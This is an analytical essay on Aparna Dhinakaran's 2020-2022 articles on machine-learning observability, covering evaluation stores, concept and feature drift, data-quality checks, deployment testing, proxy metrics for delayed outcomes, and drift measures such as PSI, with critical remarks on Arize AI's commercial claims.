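# Aparna Dhinakaran on machine learning observability, 2020 to 2022

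## What Dhinakaran meant by ML observability

Machine learning (ML) observability means recording what an ML model does, before and after release, in enough detail that the people responsible for it can work out why its behaviour changed. Companies use such models to approve loans, catch card fraud, rank search results and estimate delivery times. A model's predictions can get steadily worse without producing an error message, so engineers need a way to notice the decline and find its cause. Aparna Dhinakaran, co-founder and chief product officer of the software company Arize AI, argued for ML observability in a series of articles between 2020 and 2022.

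Dhinakaran studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, then joined Uber, where she worked on Michelangelo, the company's internal platform for storing and running models. She told the podcast Datacast that problems always appeared once a model was in use, and that data scientists tracked them down by hand with dashboards and one-off scripts. She left for a doctorate at Cornell, became interested in bias in computer vision, and concluded that engineers could not yet answer the simpler question of whether a model was working. In 2019 she and her brother took a monitoring start-up, MonitorML, through Y Combinator, and Arize later acquired it.

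Dhinakaran has a clear commercial interest, since Arize sells software for the problem her articles describe, and several of them recommend that software by name. She founded the company in 2020 with Jason Lopatecki, according to Cerebral Valley's *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability*, and it raised $38 million in 2022, on top of the $19 million it had announced in September 2021.

### From training to production

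A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay can train a model on records of old loans. Each record holds features, which are the input variables the model will use, such as income or the number of missed payments. It also holds the ground truth, which here is whether the borrower repaid. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes.

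A model can fit old records closely and still do badly on new ones, so teams hold some records back. In *ML Infrastructure Tools for Production (Part 1)*, Dhinakaran describes the usual split: training data to fit the model, validation data to choose among its settings, and a test set that nobody touches until the end. Careful teams also measure performance on subgroups, test the model on extreme or noisy inputs, and run it on past production data to see how it would have done. Banks often have a separate team that tries to break the model, and its review can take longer than building the model did. These checks are all offline validation, because they use stored data and don't affect customers.

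Then the model goes into production, where its predictions determine who gets a loan. The stored records were only a sample of the data it will now receive. The code may differ too, since engineers sometimes rewrite a data scientist's Python notebook in Java and can introduce errors. And the ground truth, which was stored with every record during training, now arrives months late or never.

### The articles

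The *ML Infrastructure Tools* series began in May 2020 with guides to preparing data and building models, and turned to models in production that August. The instalment that defines observability, *ML Infrastructure Tools — ML Observability*, is dated 3 February 2021 on Arize AI's blog, and articles on how models fail and how to track their performance followed within five weeks, though these pieces may have been first published elsewhere on different dates. On 19 May, Dhinakaran published *Beyond Monitoring: The Rise of Observability* with Barr Moses of Monte Carlo, which sells tools like Arize's for data pipelines. *What is ML Observability?* followed on 27 May. Two articles on finding the cause of a failure, *ML Troubleshooting Is Too Hard Today* and *Introducing ML Performance Tracing*, appeared in February and March 2022.

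The *Forbes* columns were written for a wider audience. The catalogue of the inclusive-design project We Count dates *The Chronicles of AI Ethics* in *Forbes* to 12 March 2021. Datacast also lists interviews with ethics researchers, a selection of women working in AI, and a piece on new categories of ML tools. The last is probably *Why Business Executives Should Be Hip To ML Tools*, which is dated 5 April 2021 on Arize's blog.

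### Monitoring and observability

Dhinakaran uses "monitoring" to mean choosing measures of a model, such as its accuracy, and raising an alert when one crosses a threshold. Observability is the ability to find out what caused the alert. She calls this being "interested in the why", whereas monitoring stops at aggregates and alerts. In *5 Misconceptions of ML Observability* (2021), she compares monitoring to sighting an iceberg and observability to seeing the part under the water.

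An example in *ML Observability* (Dhinakaran, 2023), a longer version of the May 2021 article, shows why the two differ. A video service uses a model to choose which show to promote to each viewer. Many young people join, and the training data reflects their tastes poorly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is right 80% of the time for older viewers and 50% of the time for viewers under 25. When the under-25s are a tenth of the audience, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. When they reach four tenths, it is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%. Overall accuracy has fallen nine points, although accuracy within each age group has not changed.

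Suppose instead that the audience stays the same and a broken feature lowers accuracy by nine points in both groups. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 71 + 0.1 × 41, which is again 68%. A team that watches only the overall figure gets the same alert in both cases, though the first calls for new training data and the second for repairing a pipeline. The team can tell the two cases apart only by breaking accuracy down by age.

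The word "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it in 1960 for systems whose internal state can be worked out from their outputs alone. For example, the state of a train moving at constant speed is its position and speed. An instrument that records position is enough to determine both, because two readings a known time apart give the speed, but one that records only speed can't show where the train is. In a linear system, the state x changes according to dx/dt = Ax and the instruments measure y = Cx. If the system has n state variables, it is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another has rank n. For the train, n is 2, and the stacked matrix has rank 2 when the instrument records position and rank 1 when it records only speed.

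Software engineers adopted the idea without the mathematics. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, says engineers should be able to explain any state their system gets into, including one nobody foresaw, without releasing new code to investigate it. The chapter complains that other vendors use the word as a synonym for monitoring because it suits what they already sell, though it admits that it was written by vendors too.

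With ordinary software, engineers mostly trace slow or failed requests from one service to the next. Data observability starts by checking whether tables are fresh, complete and in the expected format. Arize AI's *Machine Learning Observability 101*, an ebook from November 2021, analyses the model itself, comparing its current behaviour with a baseline from training, validation or an earlier period in production. The comparison is necessary because a model has no specification that makes a single prediction a bug. For example, a fraud model that flags 3% of transactions may be healthy or broken, and the figure is hard to interpret without an earlier one, such as last month's.

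### The evaluation store

Dhinakaran's tool for this is the evaluation store, a database of each model version's inputs, predictions and actual outcomes. She credits the term to Josh Tobin, a former OpenAI researcher at the company Gantry. Tobin's *Feature stores and evaluation stores* defines it as a central place to store and query exact and approximate measures of model quality from before and after release.

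The store builds each record in stages. When a loan application arrives, the system turns it into features, which the store saves. The model then makes its prediction, and the store adds the prediction and the model version. In *The Only 3 ML Tools You Need*, Dhinakaran would also keep SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered that prediction. Months later, the borrower repays or defaults. The team attaches this outcome to the original prediction, and scoring functions compare the two. Until the outcome is known, the team has to use a proxy metric, such as whether the borrower has paid late. The store holds the same kind of record for training and validation, so an engineer can compare this week's applicants with those the model learned from.

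Tobin's queries to the store have four parts: the models, the measures, the slices of the data and the period. An engineer could check how much worse accuracy is in the last seven days than it was during training, or compare the business results of two competing models over the past hour. In the video example, the engineer would request accuracy by age group before and after the drop, and would see that accuracy had not changed in either group but the share of young viewers had quadrupled. In Dhinakaran's account, the engineer then pulls out examples of the new viewers, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

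Tobin and Arize AI differ somewhat on what belongs in the evaluation store. Tobin would keep raw feature data in a feature store, a separate database that computes features and supplies them to models, and have the evaluation store draw on it. Arize AI puts the raw record of every prediction in the evaluation store itself. Tobin also argues against relying on feature checks alone, because features can change without any loss of performance, and the same flawed feature can hurt one model but not another.

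Dhinakaran also wants teams to use these tools before release. Validation records can show which groups a new version performs badly on, and they provide the baseline for production. This makes observability broader than troubleshooting live systems, but it also stretches the term to include much of what data scientists already called model evaluation.

### Kind or degree

Dhinakaran usually presents monitoring and observability as different in kind. In BentoML's *AMA With Aparna Dhinakaran* (2022), she describes monitoring as a red or green light and observability as the ability to trace the problem back to the data or the model. Her longer accounts distinguish the two less strictly. She gives observability two goals, detecting problems faster and resolving them faster, and the first is simply monitoring. The troubleshooting article of February 2022 describes teams progressing from no monitoring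 to monitoring to "full stack ML observability", which suggests a difference of degree.

Other writers disagree about whether observability is part of monitoring or the reverse. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, treats observability as part of monitoring, because nobody can monitor a system without some visibility into it. Moses (2025), in *Machine Learning Observability*, calls monitoring "typically a subset of observability". Much of this disagreement is over what "monitoring" means. Huyen uses the word for the whole activity of looking after a system, and Moses uses it for the narrower job of setting thresholds on measures chosen beforehand.

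The video example supports the view that the difference is one of degree. If the team had set alerts on accuracy for each age group and on the mix of ages, the alerts alone would have pointed to the new viewers. A team can keep adding alerts of this sort, but there are soon more thresholds than anyone will set and watch. Twenty features with five bands each give 100 groups. Pairs of features give 190 × 25 = 4,750 groups, and sets of three give 1,140 × 125 = 142,500, most of them with too few predictions to measure reliably.

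A team that has kept the individual records can form any of those groups after the alert, but the two group accuracies can't be recovered from the 68% average alone. The O'Reilly text makes the same point about software logs: engineers can always summarize detailed data later, but they can never recover the detail from a summary. The two practices therefore differ in kind only in what a team stores, while how much the team then understands is a matter of degree.

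Even with full records, "the why" is a slight overstatement. The store would show that accuracy fell when an influx of young viewers arrived, but not why they came or whether some other change that week caused the drop. Huyen notes that when a feature changes harmfully, engineers may be unable to tell whether the world changed or one of several processing steps went wrong. Most models in production are not observable by Kálmán's standard, since no one has shown that the recorded inputs and outputs are enough to determine the cause.

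### The Forbes columns

Dhinakaran gave executives a simpler version in *Why Business Executives Should Be Hip To ML Tools*. She compares machine learning with software, which went from a cost centre to the core of most businesses once specialised tools existed for each stage of the work. She then says chief executives should know three kinds of tool: feature stores (such as Tecton), model stores (such as Weights & Biases) and evaluation stores (such as Arize AI). To show the stakes, she cites a Deloitte Access Economics estimate that first-year returns are roughly two to five times the cost of an ML project. The estimate supports investing in machine learning, but it does not show that observability raises the return, and Dhinakaran does not compare companies with and without observability.

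*The Chronicles of AI Ethics* has more of an argument. Dhinakaran's main example is the Apple Card, a credit card whose users noticed that women were getting lower limits than men. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, replied that a third party had vetted the algorithm and that gender was not an input. Dhinakaran answers that leaving gender out proves little, because other variables correlated with it can carry the same information. She is statistically right, but the example is weaker than it looked, because later that month the New York State Department of Financial Services reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination in the card's lending. Her other example is the use of algorithms in American sentencing and parole, where the systems are trained on crime data that already reflects biased treatment.

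Dhinakaran borrows the researcher M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person using an automated system takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's hood takes the force of a collision. If a car with self-driving features misses a stop sign, the driver is held responsible instead of the people who trained the model. Dhinakaran finds this unfair because users rarely understand the system well enough to judge its risks, and she thinks it falls hardest on disadvantaged groups, who have the least means to defend themselves. She wants the builders to take more of the responsibility.

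She therefore recommends that companies take four steps. They should accept that ethical validation is essential, make data on protected characteristics such as race and gender available to modellers, stop blocking their access to it, and adopt tools "such as ML observability".

The middle two steps are the column's main argument. A team that has no record of applicants' gender cannot calculate whether its model treats women worse, however good its tools are. Dhinakaran attributes the missing data to "plausible deniability", but lenders also have a legal reason for not having it. US credit rules (Regulation B) bar them from asking applicants about race or sex, with some exceptions such as mortgages. She also does not distinguish between using the data to test a model's decisions for bias and giving the model the protected characteristic as an input. Her argument supports only the first use.

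The fourth step of her argument overlaps with her business. In April 2022, thirteen months after the column, her company, Arize AI, launched Bias Tracing, a product for finding where a model's decisions affect different groups unequally.

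## How models that pass validation fail in production

A validation score estimates how well a model will do on data like the test set. The estimate holds in production only while new data resembles the old, a condition statisticians call stationarity. Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* gives the example of the pandemic, which broke this condition for companies that used models to manage inventory. The break can also be less dramatic. Huyen opens *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* with an executive whose company paid consultants to build a model of weekly grocery demand. The work took six months, and the company was very happy with the result. A year later, the model was consistently overestimating demand for some items.

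In Arize AI's *The Model’s Shipped; What Could Possibly go Wrong?* (February 2021), Dhinakaran sorted such failures into types and gave an example of each.

### Drift and skew

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Dhinakaran imagines a model trained on film reviews from the early 1970s to tell praise from criticism. It learned that "that movie was bad" is criticism, but in 1980s slang the same sentence could be praise.

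Feature drift is a change in a model's inputs. The example is a model that predicts an album's first-day streams. It does well on Drake's albums, but when new artists and genres begin to attract most of the listening, it makes large errors on their albums. Each kind of album may get as many streams as before, but the model now receives many albums of kinds it rarely saw in training.

With training-production skew, the training data and production data differ from the start. If a team trains the album model only on country music, the model will probably do badly on the first jazz hit it receives.

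Dhinakaran distinguishes skew from drift by when the model starts to perform poorly. If a model never comes close to its validation score in production, the cause is probably skew, and the team should collect a more representative training set. If it did well at first and then got worse, slowly or suddenly, the cause is probably drift. If its inputs have hardly changed, concept drift is more likely than other kinds.

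The test is useful but can mislead. It requires ground truth from the first days of deployment, which a lender won't have for months. A lender that wants to predict repayment over two years also has to train on loans that are at least two years old, so the world may have drifted before the release, and that drift will look like skew. A bug in a rewritten feature calculation also makes a model perform poorly from the start, and resampling won't fix it.

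### Two definitions of concept drift

Dhinakaran's definition of concept drift changed within a few months. *Take My Drift Away* (June 2021), which she wrote with Hua Ai, who managed data science at Delta Air Lines, describes it as a change in the distribution of the correct answers. This definition is looser, because the overall mix of outcomes can change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and vice versa.

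Suppose a lender's model uses one feature, whether the applicant has missed a payment before, and has correctly learned the default rate for each group. The table uses invented numbers to compare the training data with two possible futures.

| | Applicants with missed payments | Default rate, none missed | Default rate, some missed | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
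| New applicants | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| New behaviour | 20% | 7.5% | 20% | 10% |

In the "new applicants" row, the default rate has risen from 10% to 17.5%, which is concept drift by the June definition. But the model's estimates of 5% and 30% are still correct. Only the mix of applicants has changed, so the lender may need larger reserves but doesn't need a new model.

In the "new behaviour" row, the overall rate is still 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 10%, so there is no drift under the June definition. But the model's risk estimates are now a third too low for one group and 50% too high for the other. A lender that monitored only its overall default rate would miss these errors.

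Dhinakaran and Ai introduce their definition by assuming that the model sees the same inputs as before. In that case, their reasoning holds, because a change in overall outcomes implies a change in the relation. But it fails in both rows as a general rule for setting alerts. Huyen avoids the problem by treating a shift in inputs, a shift in outcomes and concept drift as separate types.

### Cascades and outliers

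Many products chain models together. In Dhinakaran's example, one team at Alexa builds the model that turns speech into text, and another builds the model that turns the text into an action. The speech team improves its results by 10% on validation data and releases the new version. The next day Alexa is much worse at doing what people ask, and plays a song when they wanted a timer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old speech model transcribes 80% of commands correctly and the action model handles 95% of those correctly, so Alexa gets 76% of commands right. The new speech model transcribes 88% correctly but writes numbers as digits, which the action model rarely saw in training, so the action model now handles only 80% of correct transcripts. Alexa's overall success rate falls to 0.88 × 0.80, or about 70%. Each model would still score well on its own team's validation data. To find the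 source of the drop, Dhinakaran would track the distribution of inputs and outputs for every model in the chain.

Outliers are individual predictions, or small groups of them, that look unlike the rest. Dhinakaran measures drift one feature at a time over many predictions, whereas finding an outlier means looking at all the features of one prediction together. An age of 19 and a credit history of 25 years are each ordinary, but no applicant can have both. She suggests using clustering to find such cases and adding the genuine ones to the training data.

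Some strange inputs are deliberate. An attacker can make an image classifier badly wrong by adding noise that no person would notice. Fraudsters also have an incentive to search for inputs that a bank's model gets wrong, and a few successful attempts will hardly change the model's average accuracy. Offline validation is particularly weak against these attacks because attackers can adapt to the model after its release.

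### Broken data

Sometimes a model fails because its data is wrong, even though nothing in the world has changed. Dhinakaran addresses these faults, rather than gradual drift, in *A Quick Start To Data Quality Monitoring For Machine Learning* (August 2021). The Arize AI ebook calls them hard failures.

A type mismatch occurs when the pipeline delivers the wrong kind of value, such as a category where the model expects a temperature. The mismatch is noticeable if it causes a crash, but more troublesome if software silently converts the category into a number, because the model then receives a valid but meaningless value.

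Out-of-range values are easier to catch. If ages should lie between 0 and 120, an age of 300 is an error. But a range check won't flag a monthly income in a field meant for annual income, because somebody could earn that little in a year.

Missing values become almost unavoidable as models use more features. If a model has 1,000 features and each is present 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of records will be complete. Refusing to predict for the other 63% would be impractical, so teams fill in the missing values, which is called imputation. They can use the average or median for a number and the most common value for a category, or estimate the missing value from the values that are present.

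Imputing missing values keeps the service running but can hide a failure. If a lender's income feed stops and the system substitutes the median, every record looks complete and every applicant appears to earn the same amount. The team therefore has to count how often the system imputes values. Arize AI also recommends comparing imputation methods by their effect on the model's performance.

Setting limits by hand is impractical for thousands of features that engineers keep adding and changing, so Arize AI suggests deriving the limits from training data or past production data. If income is usually missing from 2% of records, with a daily standard deviation of half a percentage point, an alert set at three standard deviations would go off above 3.5%. Comparing with past data can also reveal faults that checks on single values miss. In the ebook's example, a pet shop's data suddenly shows only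 cat owners. "Cat" is a valid entry, so the fault shows only when the data is compared with earlier weeks.

Automatic thresholds also have drawbacks. If the daily figures follow a normal distribution, a three-standard-deviation limit produces a false alarm on about 0.135% of days. Across 1,000 features, that is more than one false alarm a day. If the historical data already contains a fault, the system will treat it as normal.

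Large companies were checking production data well before 2021. *Data validation for machine learning* (Colyer, 2019) summarises a paper by Breck and colleagues on Google's system, which hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of production data a day.

### Unity and Zillow

In *When AI Attacks Earnings*, Dhinakaran (2022) gives the real case of Unity Software, which makes tools for building video games and runs an advertising business. She reports that problems with its machine learning would cost the company about $110 million in 2022. She also mentions Zillow, a property company, but gives no figure for it.

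The Unity figure matches the company's own account. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello says one fault reduced the accuracy of Audience Pinpointer, the company's ad-targeting tool, and another destroyed the value of some training data, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer. The $110 million is a forecast of lost revenue, about 60% of it in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. It includes the cost of launching other products late because engineers were busy with repairs, so the direct damage from the faults was smaller.

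Dhinakaran writes that Unity missed revenue expectations, but its first-quarter revenue of $320 million was at the top of the company's own guidance, so any miss was against outside forecasts. She also quotes the phrase "self-inflicted wound" in connection with the earnings call, but Riccitiello used "self-inflicted challenge" in his prepared remarks. Coralogix's *The Curious Case of Unity* traces "wound" to a television interview.

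Unity's loss is good evidence that bad data can be expensive, but weaker evidence for the value of observability. Riccitiello said the company was now installing monitoring and alerting, which suggests that what it had was inadequate. He didn't explain what the platform fault was or how long it went unnoticed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the loss an earlier alert would have prevented.

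Zillow's losses were larger but fit the argument less well. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought homes to resell them. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the unpredictability of home prices and didn't mention a broken model or bad data. Concept drift is a possible explanation, since the same house may have started selling for a different price. But Barton's statement is equally consistent with a model that worked properly in a market that was too hard to predict.

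Dhinakaran concludes that "this could happen to hundreds of companies". Her evidence is that 47 of the Fortune 500 (9.4%) listed AI as a risk in their latest annual reports, up 20.5% from 39 a year earlier. The count appears to come from Arize AI's *The Rise of AI Risk Disclosure Report* (2022). Companies list risks to warn investors of what might happen, so the figure measures concern about AI, not how often models fail.

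### What offline validation can and cannot show

In *Move Fast Without Breaking Things in ML*, Dhinakaran and Bob Nugman, an engineer at the delivery company DoorDash, compare testing a model before release to the fixed test cases that programmers run on ordinary software. In the version reprinted in Arize AI's ebook, they call such testing "exceedingly important" and add that there is "no replacement" for what a team learns in production.

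They argue that offline validation is necessary but limited, because it samples the past and usually tests each model separately. A larger test set doesn't remove the limit. If a model gets 90% of 10,000 test records right, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, but that margin applies only to the population the records came from, not to next month's population if it is different.

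Offline tests could catch some of the failures Dhinakaran lists, however. The Alexa teams could have run their two models together on stored recordings. A team can often find skew by comparing its training data with a recent sample from production, and it can deliberately feed the pipeline broken records to see what happens. But stored data can't contain changes that happen after the release, whether they come from the world, a supplier's data feed or an attacker.

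Shankar and Parameswaran, at Berkeley, reached a similar diagnosis in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021). They argue that deployed models are hard to maintain because outcomes are not immediately available and because silent failures can start in any part of the pipeline.

### Canary and shadow deployment

Nugman and Dhinakaran recommend two ways to test a model on live data without exposing every user to its predictions. In a shadow deployment, the new model receives the same inputs as the existing one, but users see only the existing model's predictions. The team can test several candidates this way and pick the best. In a canary deployment, a small share of users get the new model's predictions. The team increases that share if nothing goes wrong and otherwise returns to the previous version.

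A shadow deployment can expose skew, missing features and slow responses without risk to users. It can't show how users react to the new predictions, because users never see those predictions. If the Alexa team ran only its speech model in shadow, it would also miss that model's effect on the action model. A canary deployment would reveal both the users' reactions and the effect on the action model, but it would annoy some customers.

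Small canaries are also slow to detect small problems. Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors normally buy something, and a new ranking model lowers this to 4.5%, a loss of a tenth of its sales. The shop needs about 14,500 visitors in the canary to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With 100,000 visitors a day and a 1% canary, that takes two weeks. A lender has to wait months for defaults, so its canary can only catch more obvious faults in the meantime.

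Even so, simpler faults may cause most failures. McGlohon (2021) told a conference of reliability engineers that the causes of failure in production machine learning are "usually not ML-specific things", and listed badly validated rollouts and overloaded servers among them. The abstract of *When Good Models Go Bad* (2021), a TWIML conference talk, describes a study of about 100 incidents over ten years in which a bad model reached users or nearly did. The problems ranged from models incompatible with the serving system to subtle losses of quality. Careful rollouts would catch many of these, though according to an article in ACM Queue, engineers can't easily reuse ordinary software release methods for machine learning.

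Both kinds of deployment compare models on this week's data, which brings the test up to date, but a model can pass and start to drift a month later.

### How often models degrade

The best evidence on how common this is comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They applied four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset.

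For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random release date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the mean squared error at release, so a ratio of 2 means the error doubled. They kept only pairs in which the model predicted well at first and the dataset's target showed no abrupt changes.

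Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others were accurate for a year and then failed quickly. In some cases, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. The result is more striking because the study excluded abrupt changes, and a team would least expect trouble without them.

The 91% needs some caution. Vela and colleagues don't state how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded, so the figure could include small declines. The 128 pairs also overlap heavily, so they are far from independent trials. Fifteen of the datasets cover American airports and eleven cover shares in large American companies. All the models predict quantities, whereas a fraud model sorts cases into classes.

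Vela and colleagues' explanation is also open to question, because their result doesn't rule out concept drift. On one dataset a neural network failed after a year while ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, and they conclude that drift in the data can't fully explain degradation. They are right that the choice of model matters. But a dataset can look stable while the relation between its inputs and outcomes changes, as in the "new behaviour" row of the lending example, and one model may rely on that relation more than another does.

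Models also got worse over time in later work on other kinds of data. *Dyport* (2024) includes a test of models that predict new connections between biomedical concepts. The models were trained on data up to 2015, and all of them gradually got worse on data from 2016 to 2022. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, cites a study that followed four models over 2.5 years and 1.83 million records. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year.

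These timescales are hard to reconcile with Arize AI's marketing. In a product sheet hosted by Microsoft, Arize AI claims that the average model in production "degrades in just 10 days", but the sheet gives no method, sample or definition of "degrades". The definition matters because a perfectly stable model with a thousand automatic alerts would set one off within ten days by chance. Some models surely fail that fast, but the published studies don't support ten days as an average.

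Vela and colleagues also used only stored data. A team with a few years of records could run the same simulation before release to learn roughly how fast its own model is likely to age and which type of model ages best. Offline validation can therefore be more informative than Dhinakaran's account suggests. But the simulation gives only a typical rate of decline, and it would not have revealed the bad data Unity received from a customer.

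## Measuring performance and drift when outcomes arrive late

A team can't calculate a model's accuracy until it knows which predictions were right. Dhinakaran's *The Playbook to Monitor Your Model's Performance in Production* (March 2021) covers four cases: ground truth arrives immediately, arrives late, depends on the model's own decisions, or never arrives.

### The four cases

Performance is easiest to measure in advertising, where a model predicts which ad a person will click on and the team usually finds out within minutes whether it was right. A delivery company likewise learns how good its estimate was once the pizza arrives. These teams can calculate standard metrics every day or week and compare them with the values from training or launch.

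The right metric depends on the task. Suppose people click on 100 of 10,000 ads, and a model predicts 150 clicks and is right about 60 of them. Its precision, the share of its predicted clicks that were right, is 40%. Its recall, the share of real clicks it found, is 60%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 48%. Its accuracy is 98.7%, but a model that never predicted a click would score 99%. Dhinakaran therefore recommends accuracy only when the classes are balanced. For numerical predictions such as delivery times, she suggests the average error in minutes or as a percentage.

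Lenders have to wait much longer for outcomes. Banks usually count a borrower as in default after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. Even then, anything from one to nine defaults would be consistent with the prediction. The delay for fraud varies, because the bank may not find out until a customer reports a stolen card, days or months later.

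When outcomes take a long time to arrive, Dhinakaran recommends a proxy metric, such as the share of borrowers who make a late payment. A proxy is useful only while it stays correlated with the ground truth. Suppose 20% of borrowers pay late and half of those default. If the lender starts sending reminders, the share who pay late might fall to 12% even though 10% of borrowers still default. The lender also has to compare loans of the same age, since last month's borrowers have had less time to pay late or default than last year's.

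A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can identify the bad borrowers it approved but not the good ones it turned away. Dhinakaran illustrates this with the story of Abraham Wald, a wartime statistician who studied a map of bullet holes in planes that had returned from battle. Wald reasoned that planes hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour should go where the map showed no holes.

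Her remedy is a hold-out group, for which the lender doesn't follow the model's decisions. The lender therefore approves some people the model would reject, which can be expensive. Suppose it makes 1,000 such loans of $5,000 each and 30% of the borrowers default. If it loses 60% of the principal on each default and earns $600 on each loan repaid, it loses $900,000 and earns $420,000, so the test costs $480,000. From this, the lender learns the default rate among these applicants to within about three percentage points. Testing only applicants just below the cut-off would save money, but the lender would learn nothing about the rest. Borrowers who default also end up with damaged credit records.

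Some models get little or no feedback in production. For these, Dhinakaran again suggests proxy metrics, or paying people to label a sample of the data. With 400 randomly chosen labels, a team can measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three percentage points. Labelling is too slow to catch a sudden failure, and it works only for questions a person can answer. An annotator can tell whether an email is spam, but not whether a loan applicant will repay.

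### What to compare with what

While a team waits for outcomes, it can check whether its data has changed. Dhinakaran's *Using Statistical Distance Metrics for Machine Learning Observability* (October 2020) explains how to do this with statistical distances, which measure how far apart two distributions are. The team compares current data with a reference distribution, called the baseline.

The reference can be a fixed dataset, such as the training data or the first weeks after launch, or a moving one, such as last week's data. A fixed reference is better for detecting slow drift. Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants are self-employed and the share rises by one percentage point a week. The PSI against the previous week, calculated as in the next section, never exceeds 0.001, but the PSI against the training data passes 0.1 in week 14. A moving reference is better for catching sudden faults,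 and it avoids repeated alerts about a change the team already knows about. Dhinakaran warns that comparing training data with a short production window can be noisy because of seasonality and traffic fluctuations.

Dhinakaran recommends checks on inputs, predictions and outcomes. One underwriting team she spoke to compares its features in production with those in training to make sure its decisions are still valid. A team with a spam filter watches the distribution of the filter's predictions for signs of new attacks. Outcomes take longer to arrive but can show that what the model learned no longer holds, as happened to models of traffic and shopping during the pandemic.

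Dhinakaran also suggests comparing the distribution of predictions with that of outcomes. This is closer to measuring performance, but it can miss errors. If a model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default and 10% do, the distributions match even if the model flagged the wrong borrowers.

### PSI and other distances

The population stability index (PSI) is the distance banks use most. The team sorts a feature's values into bins and finds the share of each distribution in each bin. With Pa for the reference share and Pb for the current share,

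PSI = Σ (Pa − Pb) × ln(Pa/Pb).

No term can be negative, so a change in any bin increases the total.

PSI is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions between two distributions. KL divergence, Σ Pa × ln(Pa/Pb), averages the log ratio of the shares over the first distribution, and its value usually changes when the distributions are swapped. Adding the two directions gives Σ Pa × ln(Pa/Pb) + Σ Pb × ln(Pb/Pa). Since ln(Pb/Pa) is −ln(Pa/Pb), PSI simplifies to Σ (Pa − Pb) × ln(Pa/Pb).

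If a feature's two bins go from 50% each in the reference data to 60% and 40%, the first contributes (0.5 − 0.6) × ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.018 and the second (0.5 − 0.4) × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.022, so PSI is about 0.04. If three bins go from 10%, 20% and 70% to 20%, 10% and 70%, the first two each contribute 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 and the third contributes nothing, so PSI is about 0.14.

Ten percent of the data changed bins in both examples. By the usual rule of thumb, a bank investigates when PSI is above 0.1 and considers rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25, so it would ignore the first change and investigate the second. PSI depends on the ratio between a bin's new and old shares, so the same change in percentage points counts for more in a small bin. In an example from Arize, a rise in medical loans from 2% to 8% of the total adds 0.083 to PSI, while a fall in holiday loans from 23% to 17% adds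 only 0.018.

Arize's *Using Statistical Distances for Machine Learning Observability*, a white paper based on the October 2020 article, claims that a PSI range of 0.1 to 0.25 typically catches moves of around 10% between bins. This is a fair guide only for small bins. With two equal bins, about 16% of the data would have to move from one bin to the other to reach 0.1, and about 24% to reach 0.25. The white paper also mistakenly tells teams to investigate when the check "falls below" the threshold. PSI rises as distributions move apart, so teams should investigate when it goes above the threshold, as the paper's recommendations say elsewhere.

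The table compares PSI with the three other distances in the white paper. The strengths and weaknesses listed are Arize's claims, except the weakness of earth mover's distance, which follows from how that distance is calculated.

| Distance | Calculation | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Σ (Pa − Pb) × ln(Pa/Pb) | Same value in both directions; well-known thresholds | Fails if a bin is empty in one distribution |
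| KL divergence | Σ Pa × ln(Pa/Pb) | Useful if one sample is small or has high variance | Depends on direction; can fail on empty bins |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence | ½ KL(A, M) + ½ KL(B, M), where M is the average of A and B | Same value in both directions; always finite | M changes with each new batch of data |
| Earth mover's distance | Add up Pa − Pb from bin to bin, then sum the sizes of the running totals | Reflects how far values moved; works without overlap | Depends on the feature's units |

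The claim that KL divergence suits small samples is doubtful. When two distributions are close, KL divergence is about half of PSI (0.020 versus 0.041 in the two-bin example), and random noise affects both in the same proportion.

Arize's objection to JS divergence is also weak. In *What Is JS Divergence (JS Div)?*, Arize argues that equal values in different weeks may not mean the same thing, because M, the average of the two distributions being compared, has changed. But if the reference is fixed, both JS divergence and PSI depend only on the current distribution. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends JS divergence as the default when some categories are small, because it can handle empty bins. Arize prefers PSI with modified binning.

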